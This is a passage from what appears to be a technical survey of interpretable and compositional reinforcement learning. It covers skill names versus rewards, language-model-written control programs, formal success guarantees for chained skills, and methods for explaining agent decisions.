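The `fight_enemies` skill loses a point of reward for each lost life because people removed GPT-4o's separate skill for avoiding obstacles and moved its penalty here. The skill may therefore flee from a shark while the display shows "fight". It is also rewarded for delivering six divers, since that raises the score. The rules select it by default when no enemy is close and no diver is available, and its name doesn't indicate what it does then. The reward for `surface` depends only on oxygen, although the rules also select this skill to deliver the divers.

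Even if a skill's reward matches its name, the network may fail to learn the behaviour. Emunds and colleagues check this by plotting how much of each skill's reward the agents collect. NEXUS learned most of the skills by this measure. But the plots use the same reward functions that trained the skills, so they can't show whether a reward matches its skill's name.

To check a skill's name independently, someone who hasn't seen the reward function would write down what "rescue a diver" should achieve, for example one more diver on board within 100 steps. Testers would then start the skill in many states where the meta-policy would choose it, leave it in control, and count how often it achieves this. They would also need to run the other skills from the same states for comparison. If `rescue_divers` succeeds in 60 of 100 starts and `fight_enemies` picks up a diver in 55, most of those rescues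 might happen under any skill, and the name adds little information. The name is informative if `fight_enemies` picks up a diver in only 10.

Changing the object that a skill's name refers to also helps test the name. A submarine that is rescuing a diver should turn around when the diver is moved to its other side. If it doesn't, the skill may be following something else that usually appears near divers, as the Pong agents followed the opponent's paddle.

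### Policies written as programs

A program can specify the moves as well as choose between skills, and language models can now write such programs. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write programs for LunarLander. Their method keeps ten programs, runs each for ten landings, and asks the model to modify or combine the better ones. They tried three ways of prompting the model. FunSearch shows it programs ordered from worse to better, EoH has separate prompts for different kinds of change, and EvoEngineer adds statistics about how previous programs failed. An episode counted as a success if its return was at least 200.

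| Method | Calls to the model | Average return | Success rate | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | 45 | 9 | 22% | 20–35 |
| EoH | 45 | 6 | 16% | 25–40 |
| EvoEngineer | 45 | 67 | 40% | 30–50 |
| EvoEngineer, longer run | 200 | 144 | 70% | 59 |
| PPO network | none | 214 | 60% | none |

The best program divides the descent into three stages. In rule notation, its main braking logic is:

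```
main_engine :- height > 0.6, falling_faster_than(1.0)
main_engine :- height > 0.2, height <= 0.6, falling_faster_than(0.5)
main_engine :- height <= 0.2, falling_faster_than(0.2)
```

An engineer can see at a glance that the lander has to fall more slowly as it gets closer to the ground. The program is also far shorter than Garrido-Merchán's longest extracted lists, which achieve a similar return.

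The average returns suggest that the program fails more severely than the PPO network, although Guo and colleagues argue that it is more reliable because it succeeds more often. If successful episodes have an average return of 250 under both policies, the network's unsuccessful episodes would average 160, which is a near miss, and the program's would average about −105, which looks like a crash. For a spacecraft, the severity of failures could matter more than a gain of ten percentage points in success rate.

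The evidence that the programs are readable is their line count and an inspection of the code. Guo and colleagues write that the longer search shortened the programs from 80 lines to 59, but their own results list 30 to 50 lines for the shorter runs, so the programs may have grown. Comments in the code, such as one about correcting a drift to the right, make the program easy to follow, but they may not match what the code does, and a reader would have to run the line to find out.

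### Readable structure, fitted numbers

*Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) separates a program's structure from its numbers. For Atari games, a language model writes a function that maps the list of objects to a move. The function plays one episode, and the model revises it using the recording and the score. The method repeats this for 20 episodes and saves the best program separately.

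In Pong, an early program moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and scored −8. The recording showed the paddle arriving late. The model changed the target to

$$y_{\text{target}}=y_{\text{ball}}+5\,v_{\text{ball}},$$

where $v_{\text{ball}}$ is the ball's vertical movement per step, and reduced the allowed error from 8 pixels to 4. If the ball moves down 3 pixels per step, the paddle now aims 15 pixels below it. The next episode scored +18. A reader can see what changed and why it should help, which is hard to do for an update to a network's weights.

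Most revisions were less successful, and 72% of the episodes scored below the best so far in the same run. Across six Atari games, the programs beat PPO networks trained for 100,000 steps in every game, and networks trained for 20 million steps in three. These comparisons use each run's best single episode, so they may overstate the performance of a program that got lucky once.

Ahmed and colleagues tested how much of a Flappy Bird program's skill comes from its structure by changing the game's physics and leaving the program as it was. It kept flying under stronger gravity, added drag or a narrower gap between the pipes. In several cases where it failed, adjusting only its numerical constants fixed the problem. When they reversed gravity, no choice of constants helped, because the program's logic of flapping to gain height no longer applied. In this case, reading the program gives a fair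 idea of which changes it can handle.

Simulated robots need continuous motor commands, and readability suffers. The language model writes a list of features $\phi(o,t)$, such as the body's tilt or a leg's speed, and a random search fits a matrix $W$ that turns them into motor commands:

$$a=\mathrm{clip}\left(W\,\hat\phi(o,t),\,a_{\min},\,a_{\max}\right).$$

The hat means that the features have been put on a common scale, and "clip" keeps each command within the motor's limits. Every feature has a clear meaning, but each motor's command depends on a weighted sum of all of them, so six motors and 20 features would need 120 weights. One can list how much each feature contributed to a command, as with NUDGE's importance scores, but the formula contains no condition to read.

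The labels can mislead here too. The controller for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, ran 213 metres in 1,000 steps. But Ahmed and colleagues report that the Humanoid controller typically finished 0.44 metres behind its starting point. It still earned a return of 473 because the task rewards every step without a fall. A reader who saw only the return and features about gait and forward speed would assume that it walks.

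### What happens when the programs grow

*RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) searches over whole repositories, which are folders of program files that call one another. In each round, a coding agent takes an existing repository, studies its failures, runs experiments in the simulator and edits any of the files. The new version passes the first test if it earns more reward than the original on a few sample tasks. The search then keeps every repository that is the best on at least one validation task, unless others are also best on the same tasks, and finally picks the one with the highest average reward.

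On robot-arm tasks in the Robosuite simulator, the chosen repository succeeded in 490 of 700 trials (70.0%), and no language model wrote code while it ran. Its success rate ranged from 100% at wiping up a spill to 1% at fitting a nut onto a peg. The previous best system reached 68.3% with up to 66 calls to a language model per trial, and a search restricted to one file reached 63.9%. On LIBERO-PRO, which moves objects or changes instructions to test generalization, a repository trained on the original tasks reached 45.0%, compared with 18.2% for the previous best program-writing system.

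The structure resembles NEXUS. A short router reads the instruction and calls a routine for that task, and the routine uses shared functions to find, grasp and place objects. Elmaaroufi and colleagues call the code interpretable and list strategies they found in it, such as checking that the arm can reach both the grasp and the lifted position before it moves. They don't test whether other people can follow the code.

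The LIBERO program also grew from 427 lines to 2,016 in 30 generations, mostly through special cases for kinds of object and fixed grasping positions. A single decision uses only some of those lines, so a log of the executed branches can still be short. But the program may attempt a grasp up to 12 times, and explaining the last attempt means including every earlier failure. To predict what the program would have done with a different object, a reader also needs the branches that didn't run.

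Many conditions in the code also depend on neural networks. One network outlines the object that matches a phrase, another points to it, and a third proposes grasps. A call to one of these networks looks like any other function call, but a reader who traces it ends up at the network's weights. If a decision rested on ten such results, each correct 95% of the time with independent errors, the log would be free of false results only about 60% of the time.

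`verify_grasp_lift` is supposed to check whether the gripper has picked up the object. After a missed grasp, it searches the image again for the object and may select a different item, or visual noise with a confidence of about 0.02. It then reports "lifted" although the gripper is empty, and the robot goes through the motions of placing the object. In the LIBERO-PRO test where objects from the original scenes changed places, this happened in 325 of 439 failures. In each of those trials, an explanation such as "it moved to the basket because it had lifted the ketchup" would correctly describe how the code ran, even though the robot had not lifted anything.

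Elmaaroufi and colleagues could trace these failures to a named function, which is better evidence for readability than a line count. They also found that the program never succeeded with four of the ten objects, including ketchup and cream cheese, for which it had no special branch. With two objects that had hand-fitted branches, it succeeded about a third of the time. A reader of the code can see which objects lack a branch before the robot tries them. Finding the same gap in an end-to-end network would require testing each object.

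A function's name can become less accurate during the search. In another experiment, a language model controlled the robot through a fixed set of three tools, and RHO could rewrite what the tools did but not their names. RHO changed one of them, `move_to_point`, to correct the model's mistakes. If the model calls it to grab at a point within about 7.5 centimetres of a recently detected object, the arm goes to the object instead. The correction is useful, but a reader can no longer tell from the model's call and the tool's name where the arm will go. The file with the tools grew from 375 lines to 1,253 on the easier tasks and 1,287 on the harder ones, where success rose from 23.5% to 44.3%.

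Programs can avoid these perception errors if the simulator supplies exact object positions. In *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*, Merler, Li and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents these positions, a task description and $20 worth of model use to write a program for each of 28 simulated environments. On the 16 environments that also had a hand-built planner, the programs' average success rate was between 56% and 95%, depending on the model, compared with 47% for the planners. By reading the programs and the logs of how the agents wrote them, Merler and colleagues could distinguish programs that first work out which obstacles block a route from programs that adapt one fixed sequence of movements. That distinction helps predict what a program will do in a new layout, but someone without the logs might not be able to make it.

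## Guarantees for policies assembled from parts

A plan such as "fetch the key, open the door, go to the goal" is easy to read, but it doesn't show how often the agent will reach the goal. If each skill has a known success rate, one can calculate a rate for the whole plan. That rate depends heavily on the states in which one skill ends and the next begins.

### Multiplying success rates

Suppose a task takes four skills in a row. The first succeeds with probability at least 0.95 from every starting state, and each of the others does so from every state in which the previous one may end. Then all four succeed with probability at least $0.95^4$, or about 0.81. The skills don't have to be independent. The first skill may end in a state that makes the second harder, but the second still succeeds with probability at least 0.95 from any such state.

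Long chains need very reliable skills. Twenty skills at 0.95 guarantee only 0.36, and four skills need about 0.987 each to reach 0.95 together.

The calculation fails if 0.95 is only an average. Suppose the second skill can start in 20 states, always succeeds from 19 of them and never succeeds from the last. Tests from randomly chosen states will show a success rate of about 0.95. But if the first skill always ends in that last state, the chain never succeeds.

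Matching names don't rule this out. The skill `get_key` may end with `holding(key)` and `open_door` may require `holding(key)`, but `open_door` may have been trained only from squares directly in front of the door. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) reports that two sets of rules that shared 77 conditions and had no conflicting ones still disagreed in 48.6% of fresh states. It therefore recommends checking a hand-over on actual states instead of symbols.

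A bound based on the worst state can also be far too low. If the first skill ends in state A 90% of the time and in state B 10% of the time, and the second skill succeeds with probability 0.99 from A and 0.5 from B, its worst-case success rate is 0.5. Its true rate is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.94. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) develops this kind of calculation, which tracks where and when each policy ends instead of reducing the policy to one number.

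Skills can be trained so that each one ends where the next is likely to succeed. Skill chaining, which *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) describes, works backwards from the goal. It learns a skill that reaches the goal, finds the states from which that skill is reliable, and makes those states the target of the skill before it. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz, 2026) works forwards, training a simulated robot arm to reach for a cube, grasp it and lift it. The researchers ran each finished skill 500 times, stored the states in which it succeeded, and trained the next skill from those. In the chain, the skills succeeded at rates of 0.956, 0.912 and 0.985, which multiply to about 0.86. Each rate was within 0.03 of the skill's rate when tested alone, so the hand-overs had little effect on success. These rates were measured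 over typical starts, so the arm could still fail for some particular position of the cube.

### From a logical task to a graph

People can also write the task itself in temporal logic, which adds ideas such as "eventually" and "always" to ordinary logic. The language SPECTRL builds tasks from four constructions: achieve a condition, do one task and then another, do one task or another, and do a task while ensuring that a condition always holds. This task sends an agent to room S1 or room S2 and then to room S3, without ever touching the obstacle O:

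```
((achieve S1 or achieve S2); achieve S3) ensuring avoid O
```

*Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) introduced DIRL, which turns such a formula into a graph. Each node is a region of states, and each edge is a sub-task that takes the agent from one region to the next. DIRL trains a neural policy for an edge, estimates its success probability $P$, and gives the edge the cost $-\ln P$. Adding costs is then the same as multiplying probabilities, so the cheapest path is the one most likely to succeed. With invented probabilities, the example could look like this:

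| Edge | Success probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Start to S1 | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| S1 to S3 | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| Start to S2 | 0.95 | 0.051 |
| S2 to S3 | 0 (a wall is in the way) | infinite |

The formula allows both routes. The one through S2 starts better but is a dead end. The route through S1 has a negative log-probability of 0.328, so it succeeds with probability $e^{-0.328}=0.72$.

DIRL searches the graph with Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths, and trains an edge's policy only when the search requires that edge's weight. It trains each policy from the states the agent reaches by following the policies already trained. In a 16-room environment, the amount of training grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges, while the competing methods failed on the longer tasks.

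Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that the whole policy satisfies the formula with probability at least $e^{-c}$, where $c$ is the cost of its path. The bound can use average success rates because each average is taken over the states the agent will actually encounter. But retraining the policy that leads to S1 may change where in S1 the agent arrives, and the 0.80 for the next edge would then no longer apply. DIRL also chooses one continuation for each region, even if the best next step varies within the region.

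A region can also be badly drawn. For example, part of a middle room that the agent must pass through may be a trap with no way out. An agent in the trap has achieved "reach the middle room" but can never finish. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, look for such faults in recorded runs. One of their repairs draws a flat boundary between the states from which the next skill succeeded and those from which it failed, and keeps the successful side. In one test, this raised the success rate from 40% to 80%.

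Every run that satisfies the repaired task provably satisfies the original too. This doesn't guarantee a higher success rate, and the method can't repair the task if the agent has no successful runs to learn from. The repair also makes the task harder to read, because "reach the middle room" becomes "reach the middle room on this side of a fitted boundary".

### Setting each skill a target

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) defines each skill $i$ by a set of entry states $I_i$, a set of exit states $F_i$ and a time limit, so the definition covers the hand-over between skills. Skills may be combined only if, for every pair, $F_i\subseteq I_j$ or $F_i\cap I_j=\emptyset$, which means that skill $j$ can start from all of skill $i$'s exit states or from none of them.

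This allows a very small model of the task, with one state for each meeting point between skills and one for failure. In the model, skill $c$ leads to the next meeting point with probability $p_c$ and to failure otherwise. If every skill $c$ succeeds within its time limit with probability at least $p_c$ from each of its entry states, the real agent reaches the goal at least as often as the model predicts.

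The model can also determine how reliable each skill has to be. In one experiment, an agent had to cross a labyrinth with probability at least 0.95. Some rooms contained lava, and one move in ten went wrong. The shortest route led through the lava rooms and required four skills, including one that had to cross the top lava room with probability 0.97. After 500,000 training steps, this skill had only reached 0.88. The system then switched to a longer route with five skills and set a target of 0.99 for each, since $0.99^5$ is about 0.951. Once those skills were trained, the agent met the requirement.

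The evidence for these rates is weaker than the theorem requires. Neary and colleagues estimated each rate from 300 runs with randomly chosen entry states, which measures the average rather than the worst case. They call the results "rough estimates" of the bound. Even if all 300 runs succeed, one can say with 99% confidence only that the skill's average rate is at least 0.985. For five such skills, the product is then at least 0.93, with an overall confidence of 95%. In practice, the predictions closely matched the agent's measured success rate.

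One advantage of this design is that the rates are reusable. Neary and colleagues built four labyrinths from the same six rooms. By the fourth, the system had already trained every skill it needed, and it calculated before taking a step there that the new route would meet the target. That calculation relies on the assumption that a room behaves the same way wherever it appears.

### Proving a rate for every starting state

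Testing can't cover every entry state if position and speed vary continuously. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) train a second function alongside each neural policy to act as a danger score, in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*. The score is never negative, is at most 1 in every starting state, is at least $\lambda$ in every unsafe state, and falls on average at each step until the agent reaches its target. If $\lambda$ is 10, the score has at most a 10% chance of reaching 10, so the agent reaches the target safely with probability at least 0.9. A verifier checks these conditions over the whole region, including states that no test run has visited.

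In a nine-room environment with random disturbances, the method could not prove anything about a single policy for the whole task. After splitting the task, it proved success rates of at least 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5% for three consecutive skills, which multiply to about 33% for the whole route. The real rate is probably much higher, since none of the plotted runs touched a wall. The proof also requires the equations that govern the agent's movement, which are rarely available for a robot that works from camera images.

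### A map of rooms

The method in *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2025) needs only a simulator and a map of which rooms connect. The behaviour inside each room is unknown. In the paper's examples, an agent has to reach a distant room while avoiding moving enemies.

For each exit direction, the agent learns a policy for leaving the room that way without entering a bad state. At the same time, it learns a compact model of the room. An encoder $\phi$ maps every real state to one of a finite number of model states, and the policy takes only the model state as input. A program can then calculate exactly how well the policy performs in the model, which would be impossible in the real room.

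A planner chooses an exit each time the agent enters a room. It needs as input the door the agent came through, because the policy for, say, the right-hand exit may be safe from one door but dangerous from another. It needs no other information about the past, so the planning problem grows with the size of the map and not with the number of states in a room.

The planner treats the discounted value of each room policy as if it were the probability of getting through the room. Leaving a room after three steps is worth $\gamma^3$, so for two such rooms the planner multiplies the values to get $\gamma^3\times\gamma^3=\gamma^6$, the correct value for a six-step route.

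The guarantee about the gap between the model and reality is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), which means that the estimate's error is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The $\delta$ allows for an unlucky sample of test data. Delgrange and colleagues use $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$.

What they estimate is the transition loss,

$$L_P=\mathbb{E}\left[D\big(\phi P(\cdot\mid s,a),\ \bar P(\cdot\mid\phi(s),a)\big)\right].$$

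Here, $\phi P$ gives the probabilities of the next model state when the agent acts in the real room, and $\bar P$ gives the model's prediction of them. $D$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. To estimate the loss, one records real steps, looks up the probability the model assigned to each observed outcome, and subtracts the average of these probabilities from 1. About 15,000 steps are enough for the chosen $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

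Within a room, the average gap between the real and the predicted value is at most $\gamma L_P/(1-\gamma)$. For the whole environment, the gap at the start of an episode is at most

$$\frac{L_I+K\,\mathbb{E}[L_P]}{\xi_{\text{reset}}\,(1-\gamma)}.$$

$L_I$ measures errors in predicting the state in which the agent enters a room, $\xi_{\text{reset}}$ is the share of steps at which an episode restarts, and the theorem establishes only that a suitable constant $K$ exists. The bound rests on several assumptions:

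- The map is correct, and the agent can practise in a simulator of every room.
- Every episode eventually ends and restarts.
- The encoder never mixes target states or bad states with other states.
- Practice in each room covers all the states that the agent will visit there when the planner is in charge.

The last assumption addresses the hand-over problem. If an agent practises from random positions in a room but later enters only through the top and bottom doors, it will spend its time in different states, and its average loss may change. Broad practice keeps the earlier estimate of that loss relevant. Separate practice in each room wasn't quite enough, though, because the model also has to learn how the agent enters each room. In *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, this data came from running the room policies in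 random order through the whole environment.

### What the bound was worth in the experiments

The estimated losses were between 0.48 and 0.78 in a grid world and between 0.32 and 0.48 in a map for the video game Doom. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the lowest of these losses, 0.32, limits the average gap only to about 32. Values lie between 0 and 1, so the gap cannot exceed 1 anyway and the bound is uninformative. A useful limit of 0.1 would require a loss of about 0.001.

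The estimates may exaggerate the true losses. If a room contains a fair coin flip and the model correctly assigns each outcome a probability of 0.5, the estimated loss is 0.5 although the true loss is zero. Enemies that move at random have the same effect.

Comparing predicted and observed values directly is more informative. The success rate is the share of test runs in which the agent reached the final room.

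| Environment | Success rate | Predicted value | Observed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 9 rooms, 1 life | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid, 9 rooms, 3 lives | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 5 lives | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 49 rooms, 7 lives | 3% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
| Doom, 8 enemies | 89% | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Doom, 14 enemies | 78% | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| Doom, 20 enemies | 39% | 0.087 | 0.069 |

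In Doom, the predictions were good, even with more enemies than in training. Delgrange and colleagues also call the grid-world predictions consistent with the observations, but with three lives the predicted value was over 40 times too high. Because values are discounted, the observed value of 0.010 at a success rate of 70% corresponds to successful runs of roughly 420 steps, while the predicted value of 0.434 at the same success rate would mean about 50 steps. The model seems to have greatly underestimated how long the agent would take to arrive.

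The values are also easy to misread as chances of success. The planner's predicted value in Doom was 0.242, but the agent succeeded in 89% of runs. Most of the difference comes from discounting for the time the agent took.

The method still produced a capable agent. An ordinary deep Q-network had trouble learning the nine-room task. The planner needed only four room policies, one per direction, and reused them on larger maps.

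### Proof, plan and reason

A proof that an agent's behaviour meets a specification, a readable plan and a reason for a particular action are easily confused, because systems built from skills often advertise all of them together. Each can exist without the others:

| System | Proof about behaviour | Readable plan | Reason for each move |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neural skill with a danger score | Yes | No | No |
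| Hand-written routes through four rooms | No | Yes | No |
| Pong decision tree before its repair | No | No | Yes |
| Pong decision tree after its repair | Yes | No | Yes |

Žikelić and colleagues can prove that a single skill reaches its target at least 72.3% of the time, but the proof doesn't explain why the skill, a neural network, steers left at a given moment. The danger score doesn't explain this either, since it only has to fall on average and other moves might lower it just as well.

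The hand-written routes come from a navigation experiment by Nouri and colleagues, in which an agent crosses a grid of four rooms. A route such as "go to the door, cross it, go to the goal" is completely clear, yet the agent reached the goal in only 55.5% of trials on new layouts, compared with 2% for a single network. Each skill was meant to be trained until it succeeded 95% of the time. At that rate, a route through two doors, which uses five skills, would succeed 77% of the time, so the skills probably did worse in the new layouts than in training.

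Bastani and colleagues repaired the Pong tree after a solver found a starting position from which it lost. The tree's tests explained every paddle movement even before the repair, but the proof that it never loses holds only for the repaired version. Neither version has a plan, because the tree reacts to each moment separately.

Where the agent chooses between skills, composition gives both a proof and an explanation based on the same numbers. For example, the agent in the labyrinth took the long way round because the task requires a 95% success rate and the skill for the lava room succeeds only 88% of the time, which rules out every route through that room. In the rooms-and-map system, one can likewise compare the value of the chosen exit with the values of the others, provided the model's predictions are accurate.

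The explanation doesn't cover individual moves inside a room, because a network chooses them. Each skill would have to be something like the repaired Pong tree, small enough to read and to check from all its entry states, for both the proof and the explanation to cover those moves.

Even then, the agent has to recognise when a skill has finished. Neary and colleagues assume a mechanism that does this correctly, but in the robot program that Elmaaroufi and colleagues studied, the check sometimes returned "lifted" when the gripper was empty. The next skill then starts outside its entry states, so its success rate no longer applies, and any explanation that includes the lift is wrong too.

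## Explaining a decision when outcomes are uncertain

A rule list can determine an agent's choice exactly even when the result is uncertain. On the slippery key-and-door grid, a forward step fails one time in five, but whether the agent heads for the key or the door depends only on the facts of the current state. An explanation can therefore give the exact reason for the choice and needs probabilities only for the consequences.

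### The facts that fix an action

The three-line policy for that grid was:

```
1. pick_up    :- facing(key), not holding(key)
2. go_to(key) :- not holding(key)
3. otherwise go_to(door)
```

Only two facts affect this policy, so a table can cover every case:

| Facing the key | Holding the key | Action | Sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | `pick_up` | facing, not holding |
| no | no | `go_to(key)` | not facing, not holding |
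| no | yes | `go_to(door)` | holding |
| yes | yes | `go_to(door)` | holding |

One can find a sufficient reason by starting with all the facts and dropping, one at a time, any fact whose value doesn't affect the action. For `go_to(key)`, both facts are needed. Without "not facing the key", the agent might be facing it, and rule 1 would fire. Without "not holding the key", the agent might already have it and would go to the door.

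Rule 2 omits the first of these facts because rule 1 covers it, so someone who read rule 2 alone would expect the agent to keep walking towards a key right in front of it. Rule 3 is misleading in the opposite way, because "otherwise" seems to depend on everything above it when the only reason for the decision is that the agent is holding the key.

The last row of the table can't occur on a grid with one key, because a key in the agent's hand is no longer on the floor. If we leave that row out, "facing the key" is a sufficient reason for `pick_up`. Whether a reason is sufficient therefore depends on which states count as possible.

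One decision can also have several sufficient reasons. The Seaquest submarine surfaces if its oxygen is low or if it has all the divers, so when both are true, either is enough. The number of sufficient reasons can grow very quickly. If a rule fires when at least 10 of 20 switches are on, and all 20 are on, each of the 184,756 sets of ten switches is a sufficient reason. *Backward explanations via redefinition of predicates* (Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr, 2024) constructs a task of this kind and in practice computes only one reason per state.

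### Reasons that hold most of the time

A reason that covers every exception can be long. The probabilistic version allows a few exceptions in return for fewer facts. Let $v$ be the current state, $X$ a set of facts, and $v_X$ the values of those facts in $v$. The set $X$ is a probabilistic sufficient reason at level $\delta$ if

$$\frac{|\{x : x_X=v_X \text{ and } \pi(x)=\pi(v)\}|}{|\{x : x_X=v_X\}|}\ \ge\ \delta$$

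and no fact can be dropped from it. The fraction is the share of states with the same values for $X$ in which the agent takes the same action. At $\delta=1$ this is the ordinary sufficient reason.

At $\delta=0.95$, "not holding the key" is just enough to explain `go_to(key)`. Without the key, the agent can stand on 22 of the 25 squares (all but those with the key, the door and the goal) and face four ways, which makes 88 states. If the key has free squares on all sides, the agent faces it in 4 of these states and goes to it in the other 84, or about 95.5%.

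But that calculation counts each state once, and an agent doesn't visit all states equally often. If it starts three steps from the key and facing it, it spends an average of 3.75 steps walking and one step picking up the key. Weighted by visits, "not holding the key" goes with `go_to(key)` only 79% of the time. Both figures are correct, but "with 95% probability" is ambiguous unless we state which distribution it refers to. Saulières and colleagues count all combinations of facts equally, including any that the agent never encounters.

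They also estimate the share from at most ten sampled states each time they try to drop a fact. In one example with simulated drones, $\delta$ is 1, so the reason is supposed to have no exceptions. But a set of facts with exceptions in 10% of states would pass a test on ten random states 35% of the time.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Chance can affect the result of a decision, as when a forward step slips, or the decision itself. The corridor agent of Baugh and colleagues, for example, chose left with probability 0.581 in squares without walls. Its rule explains that probability, but there is no explanation for why the agent chose left on a particular occasion.

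Finally, the agent may not know which state it is in. A robot that can't see around a corner has to act on a belief, which assigns a probability to each state it might be in. A correct explanation of its action has to refer to that belief instead of the actual state.

### Comparing a choice with its alternatives

Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, explain a choice by the outcomes that make it the best one. A factored process describes states by variables, and here the reward is also a sum of several variables, such as one for each degree requirement a student has to meet. Each value $r_i$ of a reward variable corresponds to a set of states, and $\lambda_i$ is the expected number of visits to that set, with later visits discounted. The value of the best action is then a sum with one term for each reward value:

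$$V=\sum_i \lambda_i r_i .$$

The explanation keeps the $k$ terms that contribute most and assumes the worst about the rest:

$$V_{\text{MSE}}=\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i r_i+\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i r_i^{\min},$$

where $r_i^{\min}$ is the lowest value of that reward variable. It is sufficient if $V_{\text{MSE}}$ is still higher than the value of every other action, and minimal if $k$ is as small as possible.

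Suppose a student earns 100 points for completing six electives and 20 for covering three subject areas. The recommended courses achieve these goals with probabilities 0.86 and 0.90, so their expected value is 86 + 18 = 104 points. The next best choice has an expected value of 79. The electives alone contribute 86, which is more than 79, so the explanation needs to mention only the electives. If the next best choice were worth 95, the explanation would need to mention both goals.

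Khan and colleagues tested this on a course adviser with 117 million states. Of 182 explanations, 134 needed one term and 48 needed two, out of a possible four. For a system that prompts people with dementia while they wash their hands, no explanation needed more than 6 of 19 terms. Explanations were longer when the second-best action was nearly as good, probably because a close decision takes more evidence to justify.

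The system puts each term into a fixed sentence whose wording can mislead. One published explanation recommends two courses because they are likely to lead to six completed electives "about 0.86 times, which is as high as any other action". The system uses this phrase whenever the recommended action has the highest frequency but less than twice the next highest. If the next best action reached the same result 0.45 times, the wording would still suggest a tie. The explanation for the handwashing system predicts "no prompt" about 12.71 times, but this count is discounted, and discounting limits any such count to about 20 in a task of up to 100 steps.

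The sentences also leave out the rewards and the values of the alternatives. The program has checked that the terms are sufficient, but the reader can't repeat the check from what is on the screen.

### Which past action mattered?

After an episode, people often ask which decision led to the result. Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr (2023), in *Predicate-based explanation of a Reinforcement Learning agent via action importance evaluation*, answer this with history explanations by predicates, or HXP. The user picks a condition $d$, such as "the agent is at the goal". For each action in the recorded history, the method calculates how likely $d$ is to hold if the agent takes that action and then follows its policy for $k$ more steps. It then subtracts the average for the other available actions:

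$$\text{imp}(s,a)=u_d(s,a)-\frac{1}{|A(s)|-1}\sum_{a'\ne a}u_d(s,a').$$

Here, $u_d(s,a)$ is the probability that $d$ holds at the end, and $A(s)$ is the set of actions available in state $s$. The score lies between −1 and 1. By default, $k$ is the length of the history.

Take the agent on the slippery grid with the key in hand, two squares from the goal and facing it. It steps forward. These are the chances of being at the goal afterwards, for two choices of $k$:

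| First action | $k=2$ | $k=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Step forward | 0.896 | 0.998 |
| Try to pick something up | 0.640 | 0.993 |
| Turn left | 0 | 0.973 |
| Turn right | 0 | 0.973 |
| **Score of stepping forward** | **0.68** | **0.02** |

With a horizon of $k=2$, an agent that first turns away has only one step left and must turn back, so it can't arrive in time. With $k=5$, the agent has time to correct almost any mistake, so turning away first hardly matters. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the horizon is also given.

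Because the score compares an action with an average, bad alternatives can inflate it. At $k=2$, the forward step is only 0.26 better than the best alternative, but the two useless turns lower the average and raise the step's score to 0.68. Giving the agent more bad actions would make the step look even more important.

### The cost of following every possibility

In the paper's Frozen Lake game, the agent moves on ice with holes in it. It goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.6 and slips to each side with probability 0.2. Because each move has three outcomes, six moves make 729 possible sequences, and thirteen make about 1.6 million. On a small map, one can combine the sequences that reach the same square, but a board game has too many positions for that. Saulières and colleagues prove that the calculation is #W[1]-hard in the number of steps, which is strong evidence that no method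 can avoid this kind of growth in general.

The approximation follows all outcomes for the first few steps and only the most likely outcome for the last $n$. In Connect4, where players drop tokens into columns and try to line up four, this cut the average time from 21.5 seconds to 0.33 seconds with $n=4$. The approximate scores have a reported similarity to the exact ones of 0.918, where 1 is a perfect match. This figure makes the scores look closer than they are, because the measure divides the error by the largest error possible. A similarity of 0.918 corresponds to a distance of 0.37 between two lists of five scores, and the highest exact score in the published Connect4 example is only 0.26. Over all values of $n$, the approximation chose the same most important action as the exact method in 76% of Connect4 histories and 87% to 89% of histories in the other games.

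For longer histories, the 2024 method of Saulières and colleagues works backwards. It finds the most important of the last few actions, then identifies which features of the state at that moment made success likely. These features, called a probabilistic sufficient reason, become the new condition, and the method looks for the earlier action that did most to bring it about. In their illustration, Bob is no longer hungry because he ate. He could eat because his fridge was full, and it was full because he had gone shopping.

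The chain of conditions ends early when the new conditions become too specific. In a Frozen Lake history of 12 actions, the method first replaced "reach the goal" with "be 13 squares from the start", which several squares satisfy. The next condition fixed the agent's square, its previous square and the position of a nearby hole. Almost nothing the agent could have done four steps earlier made this exact situation likely, so the scores dropped to about zero and the method stopped halfway through the history. Saulières and colleagues acknowledge that such conditions probably do little to explain why the agent won.

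### Rules about beliefs

In the Tiger problem, a standard test of decisions under uncertainty, one of two doors hides a treasure worth 10 and the other a tiger that costs 100. The agent can pay 1 to listen, and it hears the tiger behind the correct door 85% of the time. After one sound from the left, it believes with probability 0.85 that the treasure is on the right. After a second, the probability is

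$$\frac{0.85^2}{0.85^2+0.15^2}\approx 0.97 .$$

Opening the door at 0.85 has an expected reward of −6.5. At 0.97, it is about +6.7.

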